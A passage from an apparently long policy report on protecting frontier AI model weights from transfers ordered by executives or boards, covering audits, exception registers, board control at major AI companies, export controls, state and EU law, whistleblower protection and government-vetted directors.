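The third test would catch some transfers that break no rule. American auditors check whether the company approved an unusual transaction under its own procedures, and they must also ask whether its purpose makes sense. A foreign partnership arranged by a recruited chief executive might pass the first check but fail the second.

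The IAASB also requires auditors to vary their methods unpredictably. Otherwise, a leader who knows that the auditor always examines December could make improper exceptions in June. If 5 of the 200 entries in a register are improper, an auditor who tests 20 entries at random has about a 41% chance of picking at least one of them, regardless of when in the year they were made. A security team could also arrange with the board for the chief executive to give an engineer a forbidden order as an exercise, to see whether the engineer refuses and opens an entry.

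Under both standards, auditors who suspect fraud by senior managers should report it to the board or its audit committee. A security auditor who finds an unrecorded exemption for the chief executive should likewise report it to the independent directors. The next section covers what outside auditors may see and what they can do if the directors ordered the exemption.

The PCAOB's standard acknowledges that a properly performed audit can miss fraud when people collude or forge documents, and that auditors have no special training in spotting forgeries. Financial auditors can at least ask customers and banks to confirm what the company tells them. A security auditor can ask a data centre's operator, but nobody outside the company can confirm what a chief executive said in an informal conversation with staff.

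### Privacy and candour

Recording leaders' decisions can expose sensitive information. A chief executive may need an exemption from a device rule for medical reasons, or may be negotiating to buy a company whose name has to stay secret. A spy could also use a list of open exceptions to find where protection is weakest. Delaney and colleagues worry about a similar problem in companies' risk reports, and recommend sending the details of defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex instead of publishing them. Their proposed reports would count breaches of security rules but not authorised exceptions. A count of the exceptions given to executives would fit in the same annex.

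A company can keep most private information out of the register by recording only the short list of actions suggested earlier for the security officer's veto, plus any increase in the cap on outgoing data. The register doesn't need to include a leader's calls or movements. If the reason for an action is personal, the entry can refer to a sealed document that only two named directors may open. NIST similarly says that organisations generally combine logs with personnel records only when they suspect someone of involvement in an incident, and that they take legal advice first.

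The other worry is that leaders will stop speaking frankly if everything they say is recorded. A chief executive should be able to ask the security officer whether a rule is stupid without creating evidence for a future lawsuit. The register allows this because it records orders, not discussions, though the two can be hard to tell apart. A remark such as "I'd hate this to wait until Thursday" may be a complaint or an instruction. The recipient can ask which it is, and whatever the answer, the system will not copy the weights until somebody opens an entry.

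Lawyers may also advise leaders to write as little as possible, since a court can order a company to hand over its records. Leaders might then give "business need" as the reason for every exception. Approvers can send back requests that vague, and a leader who made a sensible decision in a hurry has good reason to want the facts recorded at the time. Even so, some entries will be less informative than a conversation would have been.

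## Outside checks when the board itself gives the order

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on the board as the final authority. Independent directors rule on a security officer's refusals, receive the auditors' findings and can dismiss a chief executive who breaks the rules. If the directors themselves want the model weights moved to an unreviewed site, every safeguard can work as designed without preventing the move. The security officer objects, the directors overrule the objection in a recorded vote, the keyholders approve, and the log is complete. An outside keyholder could still refuse, but the board can vote to change the list of keyholders.

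Safeguards also weaken when directors dislike an order but answer to the person who gave it. A director with no job or contract at the company may still owe the seat to a founder who holds most of the votes and can replace a director who blocks the order. A director who foresees this may stay quiet or resign, and neither stops the order from being carried out.

### Who controls the boards

| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | Whether they also run the company |
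|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes, as chief executive |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Yes, as chief executive |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | No, though both are directors of its parent company, Alphabet |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Partly, since many people sit on both boards |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, but seven co-founders control the election of the other directors |

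Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, gave Musk shares with extra votes before it listed on the stock market in June. Either man could replace the directors after losing a board vote. Other shareholders can sue if a leader puts his own interests ahead of the company's, but usually only after the harm is done.

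At Alphabet, the founders Page and Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither is an executive, so Google's chief executive has somebody above him, but nobody inside the company has similar power over the founders.

A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI and owns 26% of its shares. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases and require changes to safety procedures. It could presumably use the second power to forbid transfers to unreviewed sites, but only if someone tells it about them.

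Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly handing out grants. But she says of the directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. Neither has a seat on the company's board to protect, which is a real improvement, though the foundation's other directors can outvote them.

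### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Trust in 2023 because shareholders normally elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to put shareholders' money first. The trustees hold no shares in the company, but a special share, Class T, that pays nothing lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic expected the Trust to influence leaders' incentives on matters such as protecting models against hostile states, which is close to the problem of security overrides, but not to intervene in daily business. The appointment of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, gave the Trust's appointees a majority on the board.

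Weinberg and Pau reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was also preparing extra votes for its founders, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, confirmed it. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one Class F share, which has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Weinberg and Pau report that Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, so ordinary shares would not have given him much influence after the company listed on 19 November.

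Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Its chief executive therefore needs the support of three other founders, while Zuckerberg and Musk need no allies. The protection is limited, because the founders have worked together for years and two are siblings.

If Amodei ordered an improper transfer, the Trust could not dismiss him. It could replace its four directors with people who would, but the weights might be gone by then. The Trust has a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but it's unclear from Anthropic's 2023 description whether moving weights is one of them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous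 model.

The Trust can also lose its board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), reports that one of the four board seats the Trust fills was vacant in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. The Trust was also down to three members in August, from its usual five, after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that the job influenced his decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the company, and a mandatory gap between the two roles would remove the doubt.

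Shareholders may be able to remove the Trust's powers altogether. The 2023 design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the trust agreement was not public when loops wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The founders might easily get that support if staff rallied to them as OpenAI's staff rallied to their dismissed chief executive in 2023.

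Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust appointed both to the board. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and governance committee. Frazier calls the Trust "a gamble of sorts on the character" of its members, and vetting tries to improve the odds of the same gamble.

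### Legal limits on transfers

An export control binds a company no matter who inside it approves a transfer. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, neither the chief executive nor a unanimous board could waive the requirement for any business reason. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone.

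Export law also applies to individuals, who can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilfully breaking it. The penalties apply to an engineer who knowingly carries out an illegal order as well as to the executive who gives it. An engineer who would hesitate to cite company policy against the chief executive can more easily cite the risk of prison.

Export controls apply only when the recipient is foreign, so they would not stop a transfer to a careless American partner or an unguarded site in Texas. The government must also have imposed the control before the transfer. The June order covered two models from one company and lasted 18 days. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.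 Officials also have to find out about the transfer, and weights cross borders over a network, without customs inspection.

### State and European laws on weight security

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include executives, but a transfer that the board has properly approved probably doesn't count as unauthorized.

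The law covers some authorised transfers indirectly because a developer must follow its own framework. If the framework requires an inspection before any copy of the weights goes to a new site, and the board skips it, the company has broken the law and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The board can avoid this by changing the framework first. The company then has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, and the weights may already have moved by then. A company can also write a framework too vague to violate.

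New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably leaves the same gap. The act gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, which helps if someone inside the company regards a board-approved transfer as an incident.

The EU's AI Act is broader, requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The duty does not depend on who approved a decision, so a board that sent weights to a poorly protected data centre could breach it even after following every internal procedure, though no court has tested that reading. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

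The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and assign responsibility for overseeing and challenging decisions about severe risks. They must send the EU's AI Office any update to their safety framework within five business days, much sooner than California requires. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it. The code's suggested measures against insiders include background checks on people who could access the model weights, but these checks might not cover a director who could order someone else to access them.

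### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

An outside auditor could look for transfers that the board approved as well as ones it didn't know about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, including how leaders make safety decisions. Auditors would examine models, see governance records and interview staff. With that access, they could compare the exception register with what engineers remember and ask why the board overruled the security officer.

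Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the first level at best, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So an auditor today could find an exception that the directors had recorded, but could not guarantee that they had recorded every exception.

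The audit report is also less useful when the board itself ordered the transfer. Under the proposal, the full version goes to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Only a regulator who receives it can then intervene.

Some companies are now accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will host them without waiting for its rivals, although it wants other measures for slowing AI development to apply to the whole industry. OpenAI's first four assessors examine models and monitoring, so they would notice an exception only if it interfered with something they were already testing.

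Unlike a yearly auditor, embedded evaluators are there when a leader gives an order. If a company makes each transfer wait 48 hours after its entry in the register, an evaluator who can read the register has time to object. The evaluator also needs permission to tell a regulator, because telling the board is pointless if it has already approved the transfer. Without a law, these arrangements all depend on a contract that the company wrote, and such a contract can be narrow. For example, OpenAI's terms for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack limited investigators to about a week of events.

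### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblowing needs only one employee who knows about the order and is willing to report it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. The internal channel works well against one dishonest executive, but no director would receive a report that accuses the whole board.

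The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the infrastructure team who is ordered to copy the weights may not qualify, and a contractor doesn't. California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the government, or who refuses to take part in one. It therefore protects an engineer who refuses to send weights abroad without a required licence, but not one who refuses a transfer that is reckless yet legal.

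Going public adds another channel for reporting. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and some informants receive a share of large penalties. These rules have long covered Meta and Alphabet, and began covering SpaceX and Anthropic this year. If directors secretly depart from the weight protections the company has described to investors, an employee could reasonably suspect fraud. Federal trade secret law also shields people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, so reporting a transfer of secret weights this way need not expose an employee to a lawsuit.

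None of these laws stops a transfer, but they let an investigation start, usually afterwards. Legal rights can also do little to protect employees at the time. According to the New York Times investigation described earlier, SpaceX pushed out employees who had complained about how it followed the security clearance rules. The prospect of a report may still deter directors, since a board that overrules a security officer can't be sure every employee who knows about the vote will keep quiet.

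### Government-approved directors at defence contractors

American rules for foreign-owned defence contractors come closest to combining vetting with governance. When a foreign firm buys an American company that holds classified contracts, the new owner can legally choose the board, but the government wants to keep the secrets from that owner. An AI company whose founder controls the board poses the same problem, though the founder is usually American.

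The government deals with the foreign owner in four steps:

1. The company discloses who owns it, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency judges how much influence the owner has.
2. The owner and the company sign an agreement with the government. An owner with a board seat but no effective control usually has to accept at least one outside director. Under the stricter agreement for an owner who does control the company, outside directors must outnumber the owner's own. In the strictest version, the owner gives up almost all its votes to American proxy holders and keeps only a few decisions, such as selling the company.
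3. The government approves each outside director or proxy holder. They must be US citizens living in the country, have no previous involvement with the company or its owner, and hold a security clearance at the company's level.
4. These people join the company's cleared officers on a government security committee, a permanent committee of the board that oversees the protection of classified and export-controlled information and reports to the agency every year.

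Outside directors need votes to have any power, and vetting reduces the risk that a vote goes to someone a foreign service has recruited. These directors can also defend the security officer, whom management can't replace without the committee chair's agreement.

It is hard to measure how well companies keep such agreements, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has published some failures in a related system. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American companies and also signs security agreements with owners. In August 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which Deutsche Telekom controls, for violating an agreement T-Mobile had signed to get approval for its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly, which delayed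 the government's investigation.

T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining the two companies' systems. It said the incidents affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, and that the data never left the law enforcement community. If that is right, the cause was closer to haste than to disloyalty, and the foreign owner was not involved. The penalty was the largest CFIUS had imposed, but it came three years after the events and equalled less than seven hours of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue.

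A case that CFIUS publicised at about the same time, with a smaller penalty of $8.5 million, is closer to an override. A company's majority shareholders had promised to have independent directors, then used their ordinary voting power to remove all of them. That left the post of security director vacant and the government security committee unable to function. An agreement for an AI company would need to delay any such removal until the government, or some other outsider, had approved a successor.

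CFIUS monitors more than 200 agreements but by then had penalised only a handful of companies. That could mean that most companies comply or that the government rarely catches those that don't.

Anthropic already has part of this arrangement, since outsiders choose most of its directors and two of those directors make up its safety committee. But the government doesn't vet its trustees and directors, and the committee has no published right to approve a transfer of model weights in advance. Meta or SpaceX would need a much bigger change, because the founder would have to give up votes. Few founders would volunteer to do so, and existing rules don't cover an American founder without classified contracts.

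### What makes security rules hold

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that effective regimes combine a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Where one of these is weak, companies comply less and leave more gaps in their security. The table applies these four elements to the outside checks above and to the White House Accord. Its entries are judgements about a transfer that the board itself approved.

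| Check | Body in charge | Rule on the transfer | How anyone checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Commerce Department | Licence before any foreign access | Mostly the company's own screening | Fines and prison |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Follow a framework the company wrote | Published documents and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Adequate security, whoever approves | Company reports and Commission inquiries | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
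| White House Accord | None with legal power | None | Outside auditor | None |
| Foreign-owned defence contractors | Supervising agency | Only the government can waive the rules | Inspections, annual reports, cleared directors | Loss of classified work |

Only the last has no obviously weak column, but it doesn't protect model weights unless they are classified or export-controlled. Mitch and colleagues outline possible replacements for the patchwork. Congress could create a regulator with power to inspect companies, test their defences and suspend their operations. They rate this option best for security and compliance, and worst for the burden on industry. The government could instead make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, which is less burdensome but misses any company willing to give up those sales. An industry body could certify companies, but it might set weak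 standards to attract members. Their final option is voluntary cooperation, which includes opening government vetting programmes to AI developers. They expect it to improve security only in some areas.

A regulator's rule would bind a board because only the regulator could waive it. But the rule has to explicitly cover transfers the company has authorised. An inspector who checks only whether the company followed its approval procedure would pass a disastrous transfer that the directors had unanimously approved.

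### Whether outsiders become a new way to leak

Every outside director, auditor and official who learns how a company protects its weights is someone a spy can recruit or hack. Governments can be hacked too. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Such records include debts and personal problems that a blackmailer could use, so vetting the leaders of AI companies would create more files worth stealing.

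Much of this risk depends on what the outsiders receive. If RAND's earlier limit of 20 people who can copy weights is in force, giving five auditors the same power would enlarge that group by a quarter, but letting them read the exception register on a company computer would add no one to it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An outside keyholder can refuse a transfer without holding a usable copy of the key.

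Some risk remains because the register shows where protection is weakest. A company can't hide this information from outsiders without losing the benefit, since an outsider who reads about an exception before it starts is best able to stop it. But it can keep the number of such outsiders very small and vet them closely.

### Whether governments would misuse the power

A government that can block a transfer or approve a director might use that power for other purposes, such as delaying an approval until a company changes its product or rejecting a director who has criticised the president. After the June order, Anthropic has reason to hesitate before offending the officials responsible. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's later AI framework as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could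 not tell which models it covered or whether companies could still share them with allied governments.

Such secrecy makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. Most replies are about how to design the power. Legislators can publish the criteria, set a deadline after which a delayed approval counts as granted or goes to a court, and give the power to an agency that doesn't buy the company's products. They can also let the government stop a transfer without letting it order one. Under the rules for defence contractors, the government approves outside directors but does not direct how they vote on the company's business, so approval need not mean control.

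These limits would not restrain a government that wants the weights for itself and is willing to ignore the law. Forethought's concern about a seizure of power applies to heads of state as well as chief executives. The company's directors are the outside check on that threat, so it would be a mistake to weaken them so much that officials could move the weights without their consent. Requiring both the board and an independent outside body to approve a transfer would apply the two-person rule to institutions. This would fail if either the government or the founder could dismiss directors who refused.
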